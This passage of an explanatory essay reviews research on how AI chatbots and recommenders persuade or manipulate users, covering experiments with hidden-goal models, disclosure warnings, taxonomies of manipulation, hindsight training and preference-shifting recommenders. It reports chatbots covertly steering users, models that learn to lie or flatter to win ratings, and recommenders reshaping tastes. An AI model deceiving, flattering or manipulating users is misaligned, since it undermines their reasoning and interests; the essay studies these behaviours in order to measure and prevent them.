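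- **Process harm** is the damage to a person's ability to reason about a choice. A chatbot that frightens someone into buying insurance does this kind of harm even if the person needs the insurance, or never buys it.
- **Outcome harm** occurs when the manipulation works and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

The researchers measure process harm as the share of replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues. These include appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. As a proxy for outcome harm, they measure how often people change their beliefs or take an action, compared with people who had no AI.

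They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, investing and health supplements) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- **Cards:** They read a set of cards that favored one side, with no AI involved.
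- **Hidden goal:** They talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side but not to deceive anyone or invent facts.
- **Hidden goal plus manipulation:** They talked to the same model, which also had instructions to use manipulative cues.

Afterward, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser. They could also donate part of their bonus to a nonprofit, invest an extra bonus, or give up bonus money for a trial of a supplement. The nonprofits, funds and supplements were invented, and participants learned this at the end.

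The table gives percentages calculated from the paper's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed the option they were being pushed toward.

| | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides: investing | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
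| Committed money: investing | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effect on investing, where it changed both opinions and what people did with their money. On policy, it changed opinions, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. On health, it changed more minds than the cards did, but only when it was instructed to manipulate.

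The health result looks weak partly because the cards were persuasive. They contained reviews from a supposed focus group, and 46% of the people who read them changed sides. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. A safety team that compared the model with less persuasive cards might have concluded that it was dangerous on health too.

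These percentages don't measure harm. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for either the safe fund or the risky one, and a change toward either counts equally. The investment bonus is also hard to interpret, because someone who learned about the funds from the conversation might have had good reasons to invest. Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate honest persuasion from manipulation.

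The results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indians were more likely to act or commit money, but fewer of them strengthened their opinions. A result from one country may therefore not hold in another. Because these figures combine all three conditions, including the cards, they don't show that Indians are easier for an AI to manipulate.

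### More manipulation without more influence

In the policy studies, the instructions to manipulate raised the share of the model's replies that contained a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%. But the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, which was not a significant difference, and the share who donated stayed at 15%.

In some cases, the instructions did make a difference, raising the share of people who changed sides on health from 41% to 55% and the share who strengthened their existing view on investing from 42% to 49%. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, so they can't say whether the cues caused these increases.

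Results for individual cues were also mixed. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. This doesn't prove that appealing to fear backfires, because the model may have made such appeals when someone was already resisting.

A safety team therefore needs to measure both a chatbot's use of manipulative cues and its effect on people. Repeatedly trying to make users feel guilty mistreats them even if they ignore it, and a chatbot can move people toward a hidden goal without using any manipulative cues.

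### What a lesson about AI changes

The lesson in the experiment by Fan and colleagues took about 15 minutes. Participants acted as a language model in training by predicting the next word, copying example answers and choosing the replies that a reward model preferred. Some of the exercises showed how a model learns to persuade. The control group watched a video on the history of AI.

| Scenario | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the lesson |
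|---|---|---|
| Charity | 76% | 69% |
| MakeMePay | 32% | 26% |
| Hotel | 60% | 45% |
| All three | 59% | 48% |

The overall fall was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the fall in each separate scenario was not. The lesson seems to have reduced the share of people who paid the charity agent by about as much as the share who paid the MakeMePay agent (7 percentage points compared with 6). Persuasion rates alone don't prove that an agent is helping people or that a lesson has protected them.

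Fan and colleagues see signs of better judgment in the amounts people gave. Among those who gave, people who had the lesson gave more to the charity and less to the MakeMePay agent than people who watched the video. Including those who refused, the charity received an average of about $50 per person after the lesson and $47 after the video, while the MakeMePay agent received $11 after the lesson and $20 after the video. This is encouraging, but only 11 people in each group paid the MakeMePay agent, so that difference could easily be chance.

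It is also unclear why the lesson worked. It raised people's ratings of their own AI knowledge, but those with higher ratings were no better at resisting persuasion. The lesson may simply have made people more suspicious of any request from an AI.

Participants also rated how far their decision "was based on my own judgment rather than on the agent's influence." Those who reported more autonomy were less likely to have been persuaded. Because the question came after the decision, this doesn't show that a sense of autonomy protects people from persuasion. People may find it easier to say they used their own judgment when they have just refused an agent than when they have just paid it. The average rating was highest for the MakeMePay agent, at 6.2 out of 7, and that was the agent most people refused.

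To find out whether autonomy causes resistance, researchers would have to vary it randomly before the decision, for instance by randomly choosing half the participants to get time alone to think. People can also agree with an agent for their own reasons. When 40 donors who had watched the video explained their choice, 24 gave personal reasons, such as wanting to help, and only four mentioned the agent.

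### Does the influence depend on secrecy?

Researchers can test how much an agent's influence depends on secrecy by revealing its hidden aim to some of the people it talks to. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) did this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 people who asked an AI agent for advice. The agent had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money toward high-risk decisions. For about half the participants, the interface began pointing out the agent's tactics and hidden aims after the agent's third reply.

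People who saw no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 toward the belief the agent was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people who saw warnings. The agent had the same instructions in both groups, so most of its influence disappeared when people could see what it was doing.

This comparison gives researchers information that success rates and counts of tactics cannot. An app that helps smokers quit should lose little influence by telling them its aim. If an agent loses most of its influence when users learn its aim, they probably would not have accepted that influence knowingly.

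But Smith and colleagues did not test similar warnings about an honest agent. The warnings told people that the chatbot could be manipulative, which might also make them reject good advice. An experiment with both kinds of agent could show whether the warnings make people better at spotting manipulation or just more suspicious.

Covert influence can be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla describe an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had shifted their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 21.

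The two experiments may have had different results because participants heard different amounts about the topic. Smith and colleagues' participants had to send at least seven messages about one topic, whereas Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up. A researcher who measured only success would worry more about the openly persuasive conversation. But users in that conversation could see that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and could argue back, which is much harder when the agenda is hidden.

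### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason about a choice. This is close to Google DeepMind's definition, but other researchers define it differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behavior without their full awareness or consent, which puts more weight on what they know.

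In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) propose a taxonomy called PUPPET that separates whether an influence is manipulation from whether the manipulation is wrong. To identify manipulation, they look for hidden aims, the use of emotional, social or mental weaknesses, and messages tailored to the individual, though an influence doesn't need all three to qualify. Whether the manipulation is wrong depends on whose interest it serves, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can undo the action, and how much power each side has.

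Under PUPPET, a chatbot could manipulate someone for their own good, for instance by secretly steering a lonely user toward calling a friend. Akbulut and colleagues would say that manipulation always does some harm, because it disrespects the person's reasoning even if the call goes well.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies "dark patterns," a term from interface design for tricks such as hidden opt-outs. For chatbots, the paper defines dark patterns as behavior that steers people away from their stated or reasonably inferred interests, whether or not any developer intended it.

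Three invented cases show how much depends on the definition.

| Case | Hidden aim? | Bypasses reasoning? | Against the user's interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone company's chatbot invents a deadline to sell a plan that suits the customer | No | Yes | No |
| A travel assistant gives accurate reasons for choosing a hotel, but hides that the hotel pays it and that a cheaper one is just as good | Yes | Partly | Yes |
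| A chatbot flatters a user out of making an apology they owe, because training rewarded flattery | No | Yes | Yes |

The user's interest is a better standard for judging harm than for defining manipulation. If it defined manipulation, an adviser who openly recommended the wrong fund because of an honest mistake would count as a manipulator. Requiring intent would wrongly exclude flattery that a model learned from user ratings without anyone planning it. The most important test is whether the influence bypasses the user's reasoning, but this is also the hardest to observe.

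Users don't always notice manipulation either. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one with a dark pattern and one without. Participants readily noticed patterns such as intrusive questions or a commercial agenda, but often missed flattery and long-windedness because these seemed like normal chatbot behavior. Some people preferred a manipulative reply even after recognizing the manipulation, because they found the reply comforting, convenient or entertaining. They seem to have knowingly accepted the influence.

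### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act covers manipulation more narrowly than any of these definitions. As Akbulut and colleagues summarize it, the article bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they "cause or are likely to cause" significant harm. The practice must also materially distort people's behavior, or aim to.

Google DeepMind's experiments could therefore support only part of a regulator's case. Counting the cues helps show that a model uses manipulative techniques, and comparing it with the cards helps show that it changes participants' behavior. But participants could lose only a small bonus, and it would be unethical to risk their savings. To establish significant harm, the regulator would probably need evidence about real users, such as their losses or medical records.

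Another reason Akbulut and colleagues chose a lower threshold than the law is that a company testing a model before release can observe how it behaves, but any serious harm would come later. Small harms to many people may also add up to a large one for society, even if no single user could show significant harm.

### How reliable are the labels?

Any count of manipulative cues depends on who decides what counts as a cue. The table shows how well different judges agreed in three of these studies. The papers use slightly different statistics, but in all of them 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

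| Study | Who was compared | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Two trained annotators | Whether the agent pursued a hidden aim | 0.80 |
| Shen and colleagues | Two trained annotators | How manipulative the conversation was | 0.61 |
| Shen and colleagues | Two trained annotators | Which tactic the agent used | 0.47 |
| Smith and colleagues | Two of the researchers | Tactics and aims | 0.35 to 0.49 |
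| Smith and colleagues | AI model and the researchers | Tactics and aims | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | AI model and experts | Manipulative cues, difficult cases | 0.15 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Laypeople and experts | Manipulative cues, difficult cases | −0.05 |

Judges agreed most about hidden aims, though this result comes from only 17 conversations. They had much more trouble naming tactics. Akbulut and colleagues point out that their AI model agreed with the experts more than laypeople did, but its agreement score of 0.15 is still close to chance.

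The same AI model was right on 95% of clear examples but matched the human labels on only 57% of difficult ones. Its estimate that 8.8% of replies contained manipulative cues is therefore uncertain, since many of those replies may be borderline cases. The large rise to 30.3% is more trustworthy, because the model labeled both sets of replies in the same way. Labeling errors also tend to hide real relationships, which may partly explain why the links between individual cues and belief change were so mixed.

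Shen and colleagues also found little relationship between tactics and influence. They had GPT-4o score their 1,035 conversations using prompts from four earlier projects. All but one of the scores were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of 0.14.

The researchers then asked four AI models to predict each person's final belief from the conversation and the person's starting belief. The correlations between predicted and actual changes were better, at 0.38 to 0.46, but the best model was still off by an average of about 14 points. Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have been almost as accurate, because beliefs moved by an average of about 16 points.

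Experiments can avoid much of this problem because the researchers write the agent's instructions. They know which agent has a hidden aim, so they can compare groups without labeling every message. Smith and colleagues also used their control over the agent to warn users. They made the agent choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface showed users those choices. They did this because the AI classifier they had tried was too unreliable. People using a commercial chatbot would need a reliable classifier, since nobody outside the company can see the chatbot's instructions, and a model that learned from user ratings to flatter people may have no plan to disclose.

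## Would users endorse the result later?

Users often judge an agent's influence differently once they know the outcome, and researchers can measure this by asking them again. Endorsement is a user's informed judgment that an influence or its result was good for them. For example, someone who switched phone plans because of a countdown timer can look at three months of bills and say whether they are glad they switched.

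Asking users later whether they endorse the result is usually a better measure than counting how many said yes. But an agent may change the standards people use to judge it, and choosing a better time to ask can't fix that.

Asking households what they would pay for a second winter of energy reports was one measure of this kind. The table shows four others.

| Measure | Who answers, and when | What biases the answer |
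|---|---|---|
| Goal check | The user states a goal before meeting the agent, and someone later compares the result with it | People misjudge or leave out what matters to them |
| Delayed rating | The user rates the advice at once and again after acting on it | People who ignored the advice or don't reply are missing |
| Reversal rate | Users who said yes get a chance to undo it once they know the result | Undoing takes effort, and some people never discover the problem |
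| Endorsement after disclosure | The user learns the agent's aim and methods, then judges the result | People may be angry at the agent or want to defend their decision |

### Asking before and after

When someone states a goal beforehand, the agent hasn't influenced it yet. If a customer writes down "under $30 a month, including calls to Canada," anyone can check the phone plan against it later.

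People can be wrong about what they want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting AI help. Their choices barely correlated with urgency but correlated strongly (0.597) with how much effort the writing would take. A designer who trusted the rankings would have offered help with the wrong tasks.

People also discover goals as they go. *Compass* (2026) describes a social media feed whose users write down what they want to see, such as "Beatles History." They mostly did so in response to a post or something in their day, and they made 73 of 92 later refinements while scrolling. A list written at the start would have missed many of these. The feed's users also rated their time as better spent than users of a comparison feed did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

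Delayed ratings let people take into account what they have learned since the conversation. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends. If the extension later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, it asks whether the conversation influenced their decision and whether they would now change their rating.

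Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which had a follow-up. Trust ratings changed significantly (p = 0.045), and most changes were downward. Participants said they changed their minds because they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options.

With only eight people, the study mainly shows that the method can work. The follow-ups also leave out conversations that led to nothing the extension could detect, including those where people sensibly ignored bad advice. Asking people whether they would change a rating may encourage them to change it.

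In ordinary products, few people answer such questions. *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that ratings and reviews after use are hard to collect because giving them takes effort. The people who do respond may be those with the strongest feelings.

A reversal rate replaces the survey with a count of returns, cancellations or deleted work, much as Cursor counts the code that stays. It works best when decisions are easy to undo. A low return rate for televisions means little if buyers have to find the original box to return one, and some results, such as a missed job interview, can't be undone.

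Many experiments could easily measure endorsement after disclosure. Researchers who deceive participants normally explain the deception at the end, and they could then ask whether participants still stand by their decisions. The warnings in Smith and colleagues' experiment appeared during the conversation, so they tested whether the influence survived disclosure, not what participants thought of the result. Researchers would again need an honest agent for comparison.

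### Training on hindsight

Developers can also use later judgments as a training reward. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated them. They trained shopping chatbots as follows:

1. A simulated customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see their features.
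2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A simulation works out the consequence, for example that the television doesn't have 8K resolution.
4. A simulated judge who knows the consequence compares two such interactions, and training makes the chatbot more like the preferred one.

Training on immediate feedback leaves out the third step, so the judge has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can make that guess more favorable by lying. With hindsight, lying no longer helps, because the simulation can generate the outcome without access to what the chatbot said.

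The researchers defined utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the customer's requirement. For a suitable product, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, one chatbot earned an almost perfect average rating from simulated customers (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1), but their average utility was −0.71, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight feedback, the average rating was 0.41 and the average utility was +0.18.

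Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people, with half using each. Participants received a requirement, talked to the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
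|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returns) | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. Still, those ratings were significantly related to utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, though not for the other one. People can judge advice fairly well on the spot if the adviser is telling the truth.

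The participants didn't choose their requirements or spend their own money, so their "regret" was mild. People who bought nothing also got no new information before the second rating, so it couldn't show whether a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a suitable television. A system trained on such ratings might learn to discourage purchases, much as the booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to talk users out of booking.

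Hindsight also has to reach far enough. Suppose each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the benefit at any step can vary by at most *w*. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after *N* steps changes the measured difference between two systems by at most:

γ^(*N*+1) × *w* / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and *w* is 1, two systems can differ by at most 10 in total. The error can be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps, but at most 0.13 after 40. It is easy to check a television's resolution in a simulation, but it would be hard to simulate 40 steps ahead for someone deciding whether to quit their job.

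### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies face a similar choice between users' immediate behavior and their considered judgment. They usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted.

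In February 2023, researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm ranked first, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it, without being told which set it came from. The table shows how the tweets the algorithm chose differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

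| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political group | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement was a passable guide to what they wanted. It failed on politics, where the algorithm picked tweets that people wanted less. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so the company would have counted it as a success.

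Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger and more happiness than the engagement timeline. It was also less hostile, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines. Readers may sincerely endorse a feed like this, but it isn't obviously good for them, let alone for the people under attack.

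This side effect may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a lot and readers didn't get more tweets from their own side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, while a real platform would have far more. Users answered right after reading each tweet, so the study measured their stated preferences but not whether they would feel the same way later.

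Platforms rarely get users' answers to this question, so some researchers try to infer considered preferences from behavior. This is difficult because people consume a lot of some things without getting much from them. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a model in which one property of content is its "moreishness," or how much it makes people want more. If someone watches 40 short videos in a row, a platform may mistake overconsumption for enjoyment.

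Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose looking at when users come back. System 2 is psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking, as opposed to the fast, automatic thinking of System 1. Someone who scrolls until 2 a.m. may be acting on impulse, while someone who opens the app the following week has had time to decide whether it is worth using. But people may also return to an app that is bad for them, as with ChatGPT.

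### When influence changes the judge

All these measures except the goal check rely on the user's standards after the agent's influence. If the agent has changed those standards, the user may endorse a result they would once have rejected.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) showed in a simulation how this could happen. The simulated users' tastes shifted with what they saw, and users with certain tastes were easier to engage because they were more predictable. The researchers scored each recommender by three sets of preferences: the ones users had at each moment, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

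| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, and rewarded on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system trained for long-term engagement pushed most users toward the same tastes. Its recommendations were the best of the three systems' when judged by those new tastes, but they had slightly negative value by the tastes users started with. If users had been asked whether they liked their recommendations, this system would have scored highest.

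The third system avoided most of this, although its engagement was about 30% lower than the second system's. Its high scores on the other two measures are unsurprising because training rewarded them. The researchers also designed the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from changing people's tastes, which means it can't show how much real recommenders do this.

### The man who came to like conspiracy theories

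Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the problem with small invented cases. In one, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him one, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone, which lets him return to his usual self. The two Bobs value these actions differently:

| | Show a conspiracy theory | Leave him alone |
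|---|---|---|
| Usual Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Believer Bob | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system makes five choices, and Bob starts as his usual self. The totals depend on which Bob is judging:

| Who judges | Always show | Always leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Usual Bob judges all five steps | −500 | +50 |
| Believer Bob judges all five steps | +500 | −500 |
| Bob judges each step as he is at the time | +300 | +50 |

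In the last row, Bob hates the first conspiracy theory and enjoys the next four (−100 + 400 = 300). A system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment would convert him. If only his final judgment counts, converting him scores higher even with a single step, because believer Bob rates that step +100, while usual Bob would have rated being left alone only +10.

Asking later doesn't help here, and disclosure may not either. Believer Bob could learn exactly what the system did and be grateful for it.

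Hindsight training doesn't solve this problem, because Liang and colleagues' analysis assumes that people's preferences stay the same. The training stops a chatbot from gaining by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution, but it wouldn't necessarily stop one from convincing customers that they never needed 8K. Those customers might then rate the purchase highly. A goal check would at least show that they hadn't bought what they came for.

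### Judging by earlier preferences

Letting usual Bob judge protects him, since the system hasn't influenced him yet, but it also locks in whatever people happen to want at the start. If Bob was already a believer when the system arrived, this rule would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose user begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that always followed the user's first preferences would encourage those patterns, even if the user would later have come to question them.

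Judging the result by users' earlier preferences doesn't even prevent harmful influence. In another case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant judged by his initial preferences should push him into poetry and keep him there. But he hates being a poet once he becomes one, and every further step is worth −10 to him.

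### Comparing with people who were never exposed

Users' standards would change somewhat even without the agent. To isolate the agent's effect, researchers could randomly give only half the participants access to it, wait a few months and ask both groups to judge the same result. If only the group with access approves of the result, the agent may have changed their standards.

But the system may also have taught its users something. People who have taken a course on jazz probably enjoy difficult jazz more than people who haven't, but this doesn't mean the teacher manipulated them. Comparing exposed and unexposed users can detect a change in standards without showing whether the change was good. If a system had to match what unexposed people come to want, it could never help anyone improve beyond that.

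Unexposed people are also hard to find once nearly everyone uses similar agents. The random recommender in the 2022 simulation was only a stand-in for having no recommender, and real people would soon tire of random content. The preferences that people develop by themselves are not always good either. Without the assistant, Derek would keep dreaming of poetry, so following this standard also leads to the life he hates.

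### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test called unambiguous desirability. A system passes only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system, however their preferences could change. A program that helps a smoker quit would pass if the person wanted it as a smoker and was still glad of it after quitting.

In Bob's case, usual Bob gives the conversion −500 and being left alone +50, so converting him fails the test. The test would also block some help that most people would welcome. For example, a committed believer's objection would be enough to stop a system from talking them out of a dangerous conspiracy theory. When a person's selves disagree strongly, doing nothing may be the only option that passes.

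This is a serious drawback for people who want to be changed. Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged now, but once she is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and would object.

Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. When tired, Diana values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. When energized, she values them at +100 and −100. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only these numbers can do both. A rule that requires the earlier and later selves to agree would stop the system from nudging Diana, while one that trusts the later self would let it turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

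The difference has to come from information not included in the numbers. Diana may have signed up for the trainer, and exercise changes her mood without deceiving her. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express preferences about being changed, and suggest that adding them could help. In practice, researchers could ask people beforehand which changes in themselves they would welcome, and by what means. People who start therapy or learn a language have usually thought about this already.

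Even when users give clear consent in advance, their earlier and later wishes can conflict. In Carroll and colleagues' opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget the rule and order her some fast food. The assistant must either break the rule she set or override what she wants now.

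## Can users still refuse, decide and act on their own?

Users' satisfaction with a result doesn't show whether they can still refuse, decide and act on their own. Researchers can partly test this by counting the steps it takes to refuse, offering people a way to opt out, or removing the agent to see what people can do without it. Asking people whether they feel free is less reliable, because a design can make them feel freer without giving them more freedom.

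### How hard is it to say no?

A refusal rate doesn't show whether people were free to refuse. If 5% of users turn down a request, the other 95% may have been happy to accept, or many of them may not have found the button. Researchers can inspect the design itself:

| What to record | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Extra steps needed to refuse | Accepting takes one click and refusing takes four |
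| Requests after a refusal | The chatbot asks again in every conversation |
| Service lost by refusing | An app hides old messages from users who turn off tracking |
| Effort needed to leave for good | Users can sign up online but have to phone to cancel |

Repeating a request can raise compliance a lot. Suppose each user has a 20% chance of saying yes every time a chatbot asks. After one request, 20% have complied. After three, 49% have (1 − 0.8³), although the request is no more attractive than before. Researchers should therefore report how many people agreed the first time they were asked.

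Extra steps are sometimes fair. Chrome's redesigned warning puts the risky option behind an extra click, and a bank might reasonably ask customers to confirm that they want to turn off fraud alerts. To test whether the steps stop people who want to refuse, researchers could give some participants a good reason to refuse, such as a budget too small for the offered plan, and count how many succeed.

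### Playing again or playing alone

An experiment can also give people an easy exit. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, did this with a game in which two players collect coins of two colors. In the version with the exit, a player earned 3 points for collecting any coin, and the other player got 2 points only if the coin was the collector's own color. The researchers trained some agents to be selfish and others to consider the other player's points. They also made some agents clumsy by replacing about half their moves with random ones.

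Each of 301 people played for one minute with one of these agents and rated how warm and competent it seemed. They then chose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. People who found the agent warmer were more likely to stay (odds ratio 2.1), while perceived competence made no detectable difference. The ratings also predicted the choice better than people's scores did (0.24 versus 0.10 on a common measure of model fit).

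A researcher who looked only at points would have missed much of what people cared about. In an earlier version of the experiment, one participant disliked a selfish agent so much that they wanted to erase it from the game.

Perceived warmth was a sensible reason to stay with an agent in this game, because the agents that seemed warm did leave the other player's coins alone. A chatbot can seem warm just because of its wording, as the bank chatbot did. Leaving was also easy in the game, since people could play the next round without the agent. Someone whose chatbot has stored a year of conversations may stay because leaving would be a nuisance. McKee and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents on people's preferences, but they acknowledge that this is subject to Goodhart's law.

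### Feeling free and being free

Many questionnaires about autonomy draw on self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic psychological need, along with competence and connection to others. People rate how free they felt to choose, or how far they did what they really wanted to do. Reactance scales measure the opposite experience, such as whether people thought a message tried to pressure them and whether it made them angry.

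These scales can detect bad effects that compliance rates don't measure. If two chatbots persuade the same number of people but one makes them much angrier, the other is probably better. But a low reactance score may only mean that people didn't notice the pressure. People may also report more autonomy because they have just refused, as in the AI-literacy experiment.

Researchers don't agree on what autonomy is. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction (HCI) and found that only 58 explicitly defined autonomy or agency. It identified four main senses of these terms, and many papers used more than one.

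| Sense | Question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Does the person carry out the action? | 122 |
| Decision | Does the person make the choice? | 99 |
| Self-congruence | Does the outcome fit the person's goals and values? | 41 |
| Self-construction | How does the technology shape those goals and values? | 24 |

A phone company that automatically moved every customer to the cheapest suitable plan would score well on self-congruence but badly on execution and decision. Two studies of this company could get opposite results for "autonomy" if they measured different aspects of it.

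Bennett and colleagues also distinguish people's experience of autonomy from what they can do. Only 33 of the papers discussed both. In two papers that show how much the two can differ, researchers used electrical stimulation to move people's muscles before they could respond by themselves. When they delayed the stimulation slightly, people felt more strongly that they had caused the response, although the machine still acted first.

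### "But you are free to refuse"

Telling people that they can refuse may make them more likely to agree. In a typical experiment, someone asks a stranger for bus fare and adds, "But you are free to accept or refuse." Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis combined 42 studies of this technique, which involved over 22,000 people. According to *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, the phrase doubled the chance that people would agree.

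This is a serious problem for questionnaires about autonomy. If a designer added the phrase to a chatbot's request, users might report feeling freer and also comply more, even if refusing was as difficult as before.

However, the effect may be much smaller than Carpenter's analysis suggests. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) examined 52 experiments and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. By a standard conversion, that would raise a compliance rate of 10% to about 20%. But only seven studies had a low risk of bias, and their average effect was 0.11, which would raise 10% to about 12%. From the same 10% starting rate, the confidence interval for those seven runs from about 7% to about 19%. Because that range includes a fall in compliance, they don't show whether the phrase works. The paper also found a stronger effect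 face to face than in other settings, so it is risky to assume that the phrase would work for a chatbot.

Telling people they are free to refuse isn't necessarily manipulative, even if it raises compliance. The statement is true if they really can refuse, and some may agree because they like being asked politely. Researchers could test whether it helps people use their freedom by looking at those with a good reason to refuse. If a phone company adds "you are free to keep your current plan" to an offer, and more of the customers who would lose money by switching accept, the phrase is working as a sales technique.

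### What people can do without the agent

An agent can also affect what people can do by themselves. A student who copies a correct answer from an AI tutor has followed good advice, but may not be able to solve the next problem alone.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in math classes. Some practiced with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others practiced with GPT Tutor, which had instructions to protect learning and gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. The students then worked without AI.

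| | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Later grades without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Harm largely gone |

The redesigned tutor prevented most of the harm, but *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) points out that such guarded help has not yet produced gains over having no AI. Students with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice grades but did not clearly learn more than students without a tutor. Practice grades were therefore a poor measure of learning for both tutors.

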